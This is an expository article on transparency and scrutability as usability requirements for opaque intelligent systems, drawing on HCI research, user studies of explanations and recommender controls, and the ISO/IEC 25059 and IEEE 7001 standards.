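# Transparency and scrutability as usability requirements for opaque intelligent systems

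## Usability principles and how opaque systems break them

Transparency and scrutability are two requirements that researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, place on systems whose behaviour is hard to follow. A transparent system gives people appropriate information about how it works and why it acted as it did. A scrutable system lets people examine the information it holds, including what it has inferred about them, trace where that information came from, change it and see the effect. Most of these systems, such as recommendation feeds, speech recognisers, spam filters and chatbots, use machine learning. A training procedure derives their rules from data rather than a person writing them out, and the resulting system is often opaque, meaning that a person cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs.

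The usability objection to opaque systems is that people who cannot predict, understand or correct a system will get less out of it than they should, or will run into trouble with it, however good its algorithm. Opacity also raises broader legal and ethical questions about who is responsible for a bad decision and whether it was fair. HCI researchers have debated the usability objection since the 1990s, and a good part of the debate is about how often it is true.

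### What makes a system usable

The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a specified context of use. A system can therefore be usable for one person's purpose but a nuisance for another's. The harm that opacity does also depends on who is using the system and for what purpose.

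*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a machine that are commonly used to locate problems in an interface. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the system accepts. Designers bridge it by making the commands match the way the user thinks about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the user's judgement of whether the goal is any nearer. Designers bridge it with a display that gives a good picture of the system and is easy to read and interpret. Wider gulfs require more mental effort from the user.

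Their opening example is a statistics program in which the user plots a column of data by drawing a line from it to the axis of a graph. If it is the wrong plot, the user erases the line and draws another. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman named this style direct manipulation. The objects of interest stay on the screen, the user acts on them physically instead of typing commands, and each step is quick and reversible, with a visible effect.

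Practitioners tend to work from shorter lists. Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics of 1994, rules of thumb for inspecting an interface, include three that matter here: keep the system's status visible, give users control (above all a way to undo actions and a way to exit), and help them recognise, diagnose and recover from errors. The 2020 edition of the ISO 9241-110 standard has seven interaction principles: suitability for the user's tasks, self-descriptiveness, conformity with user expectations, learnability, controllability, robustness against use errors, and user engagement. Self-descriptiveness means that the interface itself presents what a user needs to know about its capabilities and use.

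Most of these principles depend on predictability. In *Usability paradigms and principles*, lecture material for their HCI textbook, Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993) treat it as the user's ability to determine the effect of future actions from past ones. That works well for software in which the same action keeps having the same effect.

### Mental models, user models and sources of opacity

People make such predictions from a mental model, their own working understanding of how a system behaves. A crude model is good enough if it leads to correct predictions in the situations the person encounters.

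Many adaptive systems also hold a user model, which is the information a system stores or infers about a person to adapt to them. Jameson (2008), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, distinguishes two processes involving this model. In acquisition, the system learns or infers something from data about the user, as Amazon does from purchases and ratings. In application, it uses the result to choose its behaviour, such as which books to recommend. One of his examples is I-EMS, an experimental email sorter that observes how a person files messages, learns rules from that, and proposes a folder for each new message with a one-line explanation.

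The two models can go wrong together. Someone who files a few messages carelessly may teach a sorter a rule that nobody intended. If they can't see the rule, they are unlikely to connect later misfilings with their own earlier carelessness.

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why machine-learning algorithms are opaque. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Most people lack the specialist skill needed to read code and models. And a learned model can be so large, and work in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that expertise can also fail for mundane reasons. A competent reviewer may face too many connections to check, or the developers may retrain the model every few weeks, before anyone has finished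 reviewing the last version. They call this opacity in practice, and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human can understand the system. In their view, virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

Different causes of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and plainer wording or some teaching helps lay users, but neither removes the opacity that comes from a model's size. Usability research has mostly studied the problem from the user's perspective, where the causes look much alike because in each case something appears on the screen and the user cannot tell why.

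### One dictated word

A user who types "site" into an ordinary word processor knows what will appear, autocorrection aside, but one who says the word to a dictation system may get "site", "cite" or "sight". If the wrong word appears, the user will have a hard time seeing why. *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* (Jameson, 2009) gives this example, which is simple enough to compare with the usability principles one step at a time.

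Before the user speaks, the problem is the gulf of execution. The user wants a particular spelling, but "site", "sight" and "cite" sound the same, so speech offers no ordinary way to specify which one. Conformity with expectations also weakens, because a recogniser that uses context can choose a different spelling when the sentence changes, even though it may have written "site" last time.

Then "cite" appears on the screen. This makes the system's status visible in a literal sense, but the user can't see that there were other candidates or how close they came to being chosen. That is a lapse in self-descriptiveness, and it widens the gulf of evaluation because the user now has to proofread every word with the same care. A spelling checker won't help because all three are real words.

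Next the user wants to know what went wrong. Nielsen's advice on error messages applies only when the system has detected an error, and this one has not. So the user guesses at the cause, probably "I mumbled", and repeats the word louder and more slowly. This wrong mental model leads to a useless remedy, because speaking more clearly cannot distinguish words that sound the same.

The user can easily retype a word that the dictation system got wrong, and so keeps a little control. But the user cannot see whether the system learns from corrections, or what it has learned, and so cannot tell whether this correction will carry over to later dictation.

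The last step is deciding whether to dictate at all. Jameson imagines a smartphone owner who dictates an email full of proper names and technical jargon, gets a garbled result, and never tries the feature again. It might have done well on plainer messages, and after a long period of adaptation it might even have managed the jargon.

### Direct manipulation against software agents

The best-known discussion of this complaint came in 1997, when Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, twice debated Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, in public. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates, and the two positions are closer than the title suggests.

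Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users can understand, predict and control, so that they will take responsibility for their actions. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials settled on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many more cases than expected took much longer. Odd lines of dots also stood out. He and his colleagues at first suspected a bug, then clicked on the dots and found a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. He argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

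Maes used "agent" to mean a program that learns a person's habits and interests, keeps running while the person does other things, and takes the initiative. She argued that people delegate when they have too much to handle themselves. The web was vast, unstructured and always changing, its users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She would not fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job, and she did not mind losing control over the details as long as the mechanic did the work more or less satisfactorily. She also observed that Shneiderman's examples involved professionals working with well-organised data, which is a fair point and limits how far the offender display counts against agents.

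Maes and Shneiderman had different kinds of systems in mind when they discussed errors. Maes had deliberately chosen applications where mistakes do little harm, such as an agent that suggests web pages. Shneiderman, answering a question about cockpits and medical systems, said that operators who are unsure what their actions will do tend to switch off the automation, even when it might have helped. He referred to research on cockpits and nuclear control rooms but gave no figures.

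Maes named understanding and control as the two things an agent's interface has to provide, and on one of her slides she advised designers to make the user model available to the user. Shneiderman read that line out with approval but complained that hardly anyone building agents did it. In return, he conceded what he called half a point, that adaptive algorithms are fine "below the table" provided they do not interfere with the user's ability to predict what happens. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture while the driver just presses the pedal.

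A sidebar to the printed debate shows how hard that proviso is to meet. Maes had teased Shneiderman about his autofocus camera, which she thought was an agent of sorts. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used the camera to photograph the event, and nearly all his pictures came out blurred. He did not know that it focused on whatever lay in a narrow central area, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for giving too little feedback. Autofocus is about as far below the table as anything could be, but not knowing this one fact about it still spoiled Wexelblat's pictures.

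Later work mostly tried to combine the two approaches. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed coupling automated services with direct manipulation and illustrated this with a scheduling assistant called Lookout. In 2000, HCI researcher Kristina Höök listed what intelligent interfaces still lacked before they could become real products. The list included usability principles of their own, because such systems could violate the principles designers had worked out for direct manipulation, such as predictability and control. St. Amant and Healey found the same gap when they built a visualisation assistant. There were plenty of guidelines for graphical interfaces, but it was often unclear how to apply them to an AI system.

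Two decades later, the complaint had hardly changed, though people now used these systems on their phones. Eiband (2019), in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, studied Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, and argued that such systems can violate the guidelines of transparency, consistency, controllability and easy error correction. Her explanation, borrowed from cognitive science, is that these systems contain many linked variables whose connections are hidden and change over time, and that people often bring vague goals to them, such as getting fit. On this account, missing knowledge keeps users from reaching their goals.

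### From hidden processing to harm

Jameson's 2009 article is most useful for helping designers judge whether a system that can violate a guideline will actually harm its users. He treats usability problems of intelligent systems as side effects in the medical sense, unwanted results that may have no obvious connection with the benefit. For each of nine classes of side effect, including inadequate predictability and comprehensibility, he traces a path from a cause in the system to a consequence for the user and marks the conditions that have to hold along the way.

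| Stage | What happens | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system's processing does not reduce to simple rules | |
| Appearance | The user faces actions that are hard to predict and understand | The hard-to-follow part of the behaviour reaches the user |
| Consequence for planning | The user has difficulty taking the system's actions into account | The user needs to anticipate and understand those actions |
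| Consequence for delegation | The user has difficulty deciding which tasks to hand over | The user needs to know how well the system will do at particular tasks |
| Change over time | Both difficulties shrink | The user notices patterns in the behaviour, gains experience of its competence, or sees its performance improve |

Web search is his example of a path that stops early. People who submit a query often do not know which results will come back. They welcome a surprising result if it is relevant and can easily ignore it if it is not. The processing is still opaque, but users do not need to anticipate it.

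But a person who types a query to find a page they visited last week does have an expectation, and a reordered list violates it. Jameson suggests keeping that page in the same position in the results, which does not involve explaining the ranking to anyone. Designers can intervene at each condition in the chain, and only some of these interventions involve telling users how the system works.

Menus that rearrange themselves are a worse case, because finding an item quickly depends on knowing where it will be. In his 2008 chapter, Jameson distinguishes levels of prediction. People may want to foresee the exact layout and response of an interface, only whether the system will succeed at a particular subtask, or only its overall competence. Skilled menu users depend on exact prediction. They can work almost without attention when the layout stays fixed, but even small changes can break the habit.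 Similarly, people using a drawing program that interprets sketched gestures want to know what a stroke will produce and, after an unexpected result, how to avoid repeating it.

However, users can predict what a system will do without being able to control it. Microsoft's Smart Menus, from around 2000, hid rarely used commands and promoted a command to the main menu once the user had selected it. Users could predict this promotion with certainty but could not control whether it happened. McGrenere, Baecker and Booth compared these menus with a version of Word in which people added and removed functions themselves. Jameson reports that most of the experienced users in this field study preferred the version they could tailor after using it for several weeks, though opinions varied a good deal. This is decent evidence that people value control over a menu, but weaker evidence about opacity,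 because the rule behind Smart Menus was simple.

### Lieberman's objection

Henry Lieberman, who had built one of the agents that Maes presented in 1997, thought the emphasis on predictability was overdone. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) argues that conventional programs had already outgrown predictability. Someone inserting a picture into Microsoft Word, for example, may not be able to say exactly where it will land. For an interface that complex, he argues, a better test is whether the behaviour is reasonable. A system that guesses what the user intends gives up some consistency in return for convenience, and he thinks designers should study that trade-off instead of rejecting such systems for being unpredictable.

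His boldest claim is that learning, adaptation and knowledge of the subject may make a system more predictable. The claim has some merit. A dictation system that has learned an architect's vocabulary will mostly write "site", so the architect can predict its output simply by assuming it will write the intended word. Jameson accepts a version of this, arguing that good performance is easier to predict than poor performance, which can depart from expectations in strange ways, and that people have less need to understand the details of a system that performs well.

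Lieberman offers the claim as a possibility in an opinion piece, without an experiment to support it. The architect's rule also doesn't help users predict when the system will fail or decide what to do afterwards. As the system learns, the user's mental model can even become outdated, as it did for the smartphone owner who gave up on jargon too soon. Good performance can therefore replace understanding in much of ordinary use, but it is a poor substitute when an error occurs.

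Lieberman would probably not dispute that. He wanted programs to explain what they did and why, and thought complex algorithms made transparency more pressing for designers. In the projects he cites, such as the office assistants RADAR and CALO, prediction confused users at first, so the developers added more feedback, visualisation and explanation. He reports that usability then improved drastically.

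### When opacity is a usability fault

Opacity is a usability fault when users have to plan around the system's actions, correct its mistakes, or judge its competence before relying on it. The planning and competence cases come directly from Jameson's chain. The correction case comes from his separate analysis of imperfect performance and needs a closer look, because people can often correct a system they do not understand.

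Suppose a spoken booking service mistakes a request for a flight from Los Angeles to Oakland, California, for one to Auckland, New Zealand. If the service checks its interpretation with the traveller first, the mistake wastes only a few seconds. If the traveller notices only after the purchase, the harm depends on how hard the purchase is to reverse. If the traveller doesn't notice in time, Jameson sees no upper limit on how serious the consequences can be. The check helps by showing the traveller one intermediate result while there is still time to change it, without revealing anything about how speech recognition works.

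Wood and Rebera describe a grimmer case with the same structure. An opaque recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. The officer does not need to know why the system erred, because the footage provides an independent check. That check is lost if the same recogniser is installed in a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. Whoever deploys the weapon must foresee its mistakes to restrict where it operates, and opacity may make that impossible. People need to know more in advance about how a system fails when they have less chance to inspect its output before it takes effect.

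Even contented users need to judge how competent a system is. In the 2008 chapter, Jameson writes that users may rely too much on a system they overestimate and miss the benefits of one they underestimate. Appearance can distort their judgment, since lifelike characters tend to raise expectations that the software cannot meet. Performance also varies with the content and with surroundings such as noise and lighting, so users who accurately judge a system's average performance may still misjudge it in a particular case.

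The textbook chapter *Automation* recommends making clear to users what a system can and cannot do. It gives the example of a recommender that tells people they "may be interested" in an item, which indicates that the system is uncertain. Such signals are easy to add but do not always work. Jameson points to research on text entry in which displaying the system's confidence did not reliably help people find its errors.

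## What transparency and scrutability mean, and what users ask

### Two senses of "transparent"

In older writing on computers, a transparent tool is so easy to use that people stop noticing it and think only about the task. Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre had this ideal in mind in 1991 when he wrote that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. Autofocus usually meets this ideal. Researchers who study intelligent systems now mostly use the word for nearly the opposite property, calling a system transparent when people can see how it works. The autofocus camera that blurred Wexelblat's pictures was not transparent in this sense.

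Designers can't always explain a tool to its users and also keep it unobtrusive. An explanation is one more thing to notice, so a designer who wants the tool to go unnoticed will leave it out.

Visible workings can also mean several things. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed the HCI literature and collected the questions that researchers associate with transparency. Some questions concern how a system produced an output, from which data and by what steps. Others concern the motive behind the system, how its developers built it and keep improving it, or whether any intelligent processing is going on. On the last question, Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, suspect that many people who read a social network's news feed do not realise that an algorithm selects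 it for them. ISO's definition calls for appropriate information to reach the relevant stakeholders but does not specify which of these questions the information must cover.

### Scrutability in Kay's account

The term "scrutability" comes largely from the work of Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) explains it with an invented reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper, Mynews, picks stories to suit her. Jane wonders why its model of her includes a liking for Flipper films and the music of the Australian composer Carr-Boyd.

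To find out, she needs the value the system stores for each interest and a record of the processes that produced it. The record might show that she gave high ratings to several Flipper films and other children's films about animals, or that she ordered some from an online service that shares its data with Mynews. She might also not know what a category such as contemporary art music means in the system, how to change the model, or how Mynews uses the model to produce a page of headlines. Scrutability in Kay's sense covers all of these questions.

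Her strongest reason for it is that users should be able to feel in control. Once people know that a system has adapted a screen to them, they wonder what it changed, what someone else would see, and whether they are missing anything. She also cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to see their data in intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

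Users can feel in control of a system without being in control of it. A slider connected to nothing might produce the feeling, at least for a while. Kay wants users to feel in control, but her requirement is stricter than that, since Jane can compare a stored interest with the ratings behind it and would probably notice if her corrections had no effect.

*How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, a 2003 paper on a teaching system from the same university, gives three further reasons for scrutability: people should control their private information, an electronic teacher should account for its actions so that the learner remains in charge, and scrutability might improve learning. The paper argues that learners should be able to ask how the system adapted a page and how it might teach the same material to someone else.

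### Seven aims of explanation

Explanations are the usual way to make a system transparent, and they can also give people a starting point for correcting it. Designers also add them for other reasons, some of them commercial. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) listed seven aims an explanation can serve. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, treated the list as canonical in their field and turned each aim into a statement that people could rate. The table paraphrases the aims and the statements.

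| Aim | What the explanation should do | Statement for respondents to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | I can see what the recommendation rests on |
| Scrutability | Let people tell the system it is wrong | I could comment on how well it understood my tastes |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | It helps me trust the recommendation |
| Effectiveness | Help people choose well | It helps me judge how much I will like the film |
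| Persuasiveness | Get people to try or buy | It makes me want to watch the film |
| Efficiency | Help people choose faster | It helps me decide sooner |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | It would make picking a film easier |

This definition of scrutability is narrower than Kay's. A thumbs-down button lets a user tell the system it is wrong, but Jane could press one every morning without learning what Mynews had stored about her.

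An explanation can serve one aim without serving another. Amazon's line about what other customers also bought is fairly transparent, because it gives some idea of how the system chose a product. "It is a funny comedy" may help a person choose well, but it isn't transparent if the system picked the film by collaborative filtering, which relies on the preferences of people with similar tastes and may take no account of whether a film is funny.

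Aims can also conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff measured effectiveness by asking participants to rate an item from its explanation alone, try it, and rate it again. A small gap between the ratings means the explanation gave an accurate impression. Some participants read plain explanations, which might list a film's genres and its average rating from other users, such as 4 out of 5. Others read personalised explanations, which picked out features that mattered to them and might begin with an expression of regret that the film belonged to a genre they did not want to see.

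The researchers expected personalisation to help people decide, but in their studies of films and cameras it made the explanations less effective. In some of these studies participants read online reviews instead of trying the item, but in one they watched the films. In her inaugural lecture, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, Tintarev (2023) said that people were nonetheless more satisfied with the personalised explanations. In 2012 the researchers had written more cautiously that personalisation "may improve" satisfaction. If the effect is real, a company that measured only customer satisfaction would choose the explanations that led to worse decisions.

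Jannach and colleagues describe a laboratory study with 105 participants in which speed conflicted with good decisions. With tag clouds, which display a film's features as a cluster of words, people's first ratings almost matched the ratings they gave after seeing full details and a trailer, but the clouds took significantly longer to read. A count of how many other users had rated the film highly made people overestimate it more than any other explanation did, so a seller might well prefer the count.

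Balog and Radlinski tested whether people who receive explanations can tell the seven aims apart. They had crowd workers recommend films to strangers who had described their tastes, and write each explanation to serve one aim. The 107 strangers who completed the study then rated the explanations they received on all seven. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency tended to rise and fall together. Transparency and scrutability correlated less with those five and with each other. All the correlations were at least moderate, but this is decent evidence that people distinguish the two requirements from the general quality of an explanation.

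The transparency scores support this. As a baseline, the researchers showed people an ordinary film synopsis from a search engine. When respondents judged one film at a time, the synopsis averaged 3.12 on a four-point scale for persuasiveness, close to the best result, but only 2.76 for transparency, compared with 3.20 for explanations that workers had written to reveal their reasoning.

Oddly, explanations written to be scrutable averaged 2.77 for scrutability, below the 3.15 for explanations written to be transparent. Balog and Radlinski had told the workers who wrote the scrutable ones to highlight their assumptions so that the recipient could correct them. One likely reason for the low score is that respondents saw only a paragraph of text and had to imagine being able to correct it. Their answers on scrutability were also less consistent than on any other aim.

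Researchers have studied transparency much more than scrutability. Transparency is the most common purpose in the literature on explaining recommendations, while a review that Jannach and colleagues cite found only seven works on scrutability among more than 200 papers.

### Mindsets, involvement and knowledge

Transparency and scrutability are two of several similar terms, including explainability, interpretability, intelligibility and accountability. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably while making quite different assumptions about users. Eiband and colleagues tried to make these assumptions explicit. They read 222 papers, noted the user questions implied in each, wrote the questions on cards, and rearranged the cards until categories emerged, which gave them a framework with three dimensions.

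The first is the user's mindset, or what the person wants to know. Someone with a utilitarian mindset wants to predict and control the system to reach a practical goal, as Airbnb hosts do when their income depends on a ranking. Someone with an interpretive mindset wants to make sense of an experience, such as no longer seeing a friend's posts. Someone with a critical mindset asks whether the system is fair, lawful or well made, and may not even use it.

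Users with any of these mindsets can ask the same question. "Why did the system do that?" may be a request for the features that carried the most weight, for an account that fits the user's daily life, or for a justification by a community's norms. An explanation that satisfies one user may therefore not answer what another meant to ask.

Involvement concerns how people gain their knowledge. Passive users receive information from the system, while active users send it information by correcting it, giving feedback or experimenting. For example, they might switch off GPS in a city guide to see how the suggestions change. Users who click "why?" and read the answer are still passive, even though they started the exchange, because the system makes no use of what they know.

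The framework's last dimension is the knowledge people end up with:

- Output knowledge is about a single result, such as one film recommendation.
- Process knowledge is about the model and the steps that lead to results in general.
- Interaction knowledge is knowing how to do something with the system, such as correcting an error.
- Meta knowledge is about matters beyond use, such as how a company developed the system, which a person might learn from a developer's blog.

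Eiband and colleagues add that knowledge should be rigorous, meaning truthful and complete, and relevant. Relevance is a separate requirement because a rigorous explanation can still be useless to the reader.

The main difference between the two requirements is easiest to see when the framework's dimensions stand side by side.

| | Transparency | Scrutability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Why did the system do this? | What else does it believe about me, and how do I tell it what I want? |
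| Involvement | Passive: the system informs the user | Active: the user inspects and controls a user model |
| Knowledge | Output and process, sometimes meta | Output and process, often interaction |

Tintarev gives an example of transparency without scrutability. She and her colleagues trained models to label search results on disputed topics as for, against or neutral, and asked people to guess from an explanation which label the model had given. Some combinations of model and explanation worked better than others. Participants had no way to change the labels, even if they could predict all of them, including the model's mistakes.

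The boundary between transparency and scrutability is not sharp. Eiband and colleagues treat "why" questions as typical of passive users in one part of their paper and as active inquiry in another, and they acknowledge that the terms overlap. A settings page that shows a stored interest next to a delete button serves both requirements, but checking the interest, deciding that it is wrong and predicting the effect of deleting it takes more effort than reading the page.

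Kay and her colleague Bob Kummerfeld wrote of the "real effort" involved, and few of the students who used the Sydney teaching systems made that effort. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for an early version. Of these, 29% explored how it adapted its pages, and 27% of that group, or about nine people, checked what it had included or left out. The researchers later asked five people to use a redesigned version to find an explanation of the changes to a page. Three needed help to find the link, one found it unaided, and a browser fault opened it for the fifth. Participants could generally follow the explanation once they reached it, although one never worked out how to change the profile.

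Amazon's customers behaved similarly. The company let them exclude a past purchase, such as a gift, from the data behind their recommendations. In a survey that Jannach and colleagues describe, more than 90% of participants knew they could influence their recommendations somehow, but only 20% knew of the page for doing so and about 8% had used it. Around three-quarters found the exclusion option very clear or could guess what it meant, so confusion does not explain the low use.

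A separate group of participants gave reasons for not using the feature. About a third had no interest in recommendations. About a quarter thought it was too much effort, and a similar share feared bad consequences such as irreversible changes to their profile. Another reason, given by 19%, was privacy. An undo button might persuade those who feared doing damage, but probably not those who did not care about recommendations.

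### The pragmatic and the normative case

Whether such low use counts against scrutability depends on why a designer provides it. Eiband and colleagues distinguish two perspectives. On the pragmatic view, the purpose is to help people use a system in better and more informed ways. Readers who know why a story appeared can judge how much to rely on the selection, and those who can delete a mistaken interest should get better stories. If hardly anyone opens the page that lets them do this, the designer should make it easier to find or work on something else.

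The normative view, which is based on law and ethics, holds that people have a claim to know how a system reached a decision about them and to challenge it, whether or not this makes them more efficient users. The best-known example is the "right to explanation" that some scholars find in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though others dispute how far it extends. Kay's appeal to the 1995 directive and the Sydney researchers' belief that an electronic teacher should account for its actions are both normative arguments for scrutability. On this view, a correction page that 8% of customers use may be well worth having, just as a court of appeal is worth having even though most people never use one.

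Eiband and colleagues object that normative arguments are not based on what people need while using a particular system, and so often do not specify how to benefit them. For example, a company can publish a legally adequate notice that no customer can act on. The weakness of the pragmatic view is that it gives designers no reason to explain a system to people who are content with it, even if it treats them unfairly and they have not noticed.

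The three researchers adopt the pragmatic view, which fits awkwardly with their own critical mindset, since a person who asks whether a system is fair may never use it. They reply that intelligent systems in finance, medicine and law now affect people well beyond direct use. That is true, but it makes the argument largely normative. An extended journal version, *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2022), also discusses stakeholders and trust and includes material for design sessions.

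### What users and designers ask for

Much of the vocabulary for users' questions comes from Brian Lim and Anind Dey. In 2009 they ran two experiments on what people want to know about context-aware applications, which sense the user's situation and act on it. Suppose a phone mutes itself when it detects a meeting. Its owner may ask why it muted just now, why it didn't mute in the cinema, what it would do if the meeting moved to a café, and how to make it ring for a call from home. An explanation alone can answer the "why" and "why not" questions. The owner can explore "what if" questions by experimenting, and "how to" questions are requests for control.

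Lists like this are widespread, but Eiband and colleagues point out that researchers do not always elicit the questions from actual users. They give Kay and Kummerfeld's questions as one example, and Jane is a fictional user. Such questions are a reasonable way to start a design, but they are poor evidence of what users want to know.

In 2020, Vera Liao and two colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. They used a prepared list of questions to prompt discussion, then revised it into the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. The bank keeps "why", "why not" and "what if", and also has questions about the data a system learned from, what its output means, how often it makes mistakes, and how it works overall. Two further categories cover what would have to change to produce a different result, and what could change without affecting the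 result.

The interviews also produced questions that the prepared categories did not cover, such as how a system will change over time and whether users can improve it. Both seem closer to scrutability than to transparency. The evidence is still second-hand, since the designers were reporting what users had asked or what they expected users to ask.

In a 2019 study, Eiband and four colleagues examined users' complaints about Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. They analysed 45,448 Google Play reviews with software that detects sentiment and groups texts by topic, looking for problems they could attribute to the apps' algorithms. They then surveyed 286 people about how they coped with such problems and what support they wanted. The problems concerned content, the algorithm itself, users' choices and feedback. The researchers concluded that designers should give users control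 and explain outputs rather than processes.

Reviewers are not a representative sample of users, and the researchers had to judge which complaints an algorithm had caused. But the reviewers had been trying to do something with the app, so their complaints are better evidence of what users need than questions thought up without using it. The conclusion also goes against much of the research on explanations. Users mostly want to know about one bad result and how to stop it happening again, while designers who equate transparency with showing how a model works explain the process instead.

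This demand for control seems to conflict with the finding that only 8% of Amazon customers used the control they had. Timing may explain part of the difference. Reviewers write when something has just gone wrong, while Amazon asked customers to visit a page and maintain a profile that was causing them no obvious trouble. If timing matters, a correction option next to the mistake should get more use than a separate settings page, though neither study tested this.

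In 2023 Sunnie Kim and colleagues published interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users wanted practically useful information more than technical detail. They hoped explanations would help them decide when to trust an identification, improve their own birding, give the app better photographs and recordings, and send its developers useful feedback. Someone who takes a clearer photograph after reading an explanation gets a better result without editing anything the system has learned. Neither "transparent" nor "scrutable" quite describes this use of explanations.

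These studies dealt mainly with recommenders, assistants and classifiers, and users of general-purpose chatbots may have different priorities. In some jobs, even a good explanation may be the wrong thing to offer. Tintarev cites the Dutch police, who found that interpreting and filtering the output of their predictive policing system was too difficult to leave to officers, so they set up an intelligence unit to translate it into what officers had to do.

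## How the requirements are written down and measured

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program can ask for it to be transparent, but it can hold the supplier to that only if both agree on what counts as transparent. Standards bodies, legislators and researchers have all tried to define this, and transparency now has several official definitions. Scrutability has no official definition under that name, though parts of it appear in rules on user control and access to personal data.

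### The ISO/IEC quality model

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the SQuaRE family of software quality standards. These divide quality into characteristics, such as reliability and security, and then into sub-characteristics that a buyer or tester can work through one at a time. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) extended the scheme to AI systems and added two sub-characteristics to usability. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in the system's functioning appropriately and in time. Transparency is the degree to which relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system.

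Transparency also appears under satisfaction in a separate model of quality in use, which covers how well a product serves people in a real setting. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) lists the same two placements in the draft of that edition. Both placements make sense because a tester can check whether documentation exists, but only users can tell whether it helped them.

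The explanatory text on transparency is mostly about engineering. It lists the system's components, models, training data, benchmarks and logs, and says that good records make malfunctions easier to investigate. A dictation program could have all of these and its user could still not know why it wrote "cite".

The text on user controllability also allows "another external agent" to take the place of a human. On that reading, a system that a monitoring program can halt would count as controllable, even if the user has no control over it. Intervenability, a related property listed under security, concerns an operator stepping in to prevent harm.

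ISO and IEC are now revising the standard. The draft second edition, which the European standards committee CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps both definitions. It lists the two sub-characteristics under "interaction capability", the new name for usability in the general model for software, and transparency stays in quality in use. The draft also introduces a model for AI services. One characteristic in that model, traceability, means tracing a service's outcomes to or from the needs of its users. This differs from Kay's demand that people be able to trace where a stored interest came from.

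Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. ISO still listed it at that stage in June, but by September *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on arc42's community website about software quality, described it as a final draft. CEN forecasts publication in Europe for July 2027. The 2023 edition remains current until ISO replaces it.

Neither edition explains how to test a product. For that, ISO/IEC (2024) issued separate guidance, TS 25058, which treats the two requirements very unequally. To test controllability, an evaluator sends the system instructions and checks four things:

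- correctness: the system carries out a correct instruction and stays as it is after an incorrect one
- duration: how long the intervention takes
- reliability: whether the control still works during faults, which the evaluator can introduce deliberately
- effort: how many operations the person has to perform

The guidance gives only general advice on transparency, for example that information should be "open, comprehensive and understandable" and that the organisation should communicate the system's risks honestly. It sets no thresholds for anything, on the grounds that they vary from system to system. An evaluator could easily apply the controllability tests to Jane's electronic newspaper by timing how long it takes to delete the Flipper interest and counting the clicks, but would have to invent a transparency test. The next edition may help, since ISO says it contains a set of quality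 measures.

### The graded levels of IEEE 7001

The engineers' association IEEE took a different approach in IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, wanted assessors to be able to measure transparency. Their definition is stricter than ISO's. It requires the information to be honest, bear on the causes of an action or decision, and be presented in a form meaningful to the recipient.

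The standard has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) lists the levels for users, and the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe gives robot examples for most of them.

| Level | What users receive | Example for a robot |
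|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | |
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles of operation | A user manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation of the robot's behaviour |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A "why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | A "what would you do if…?" function |
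| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Not defined in the draft |

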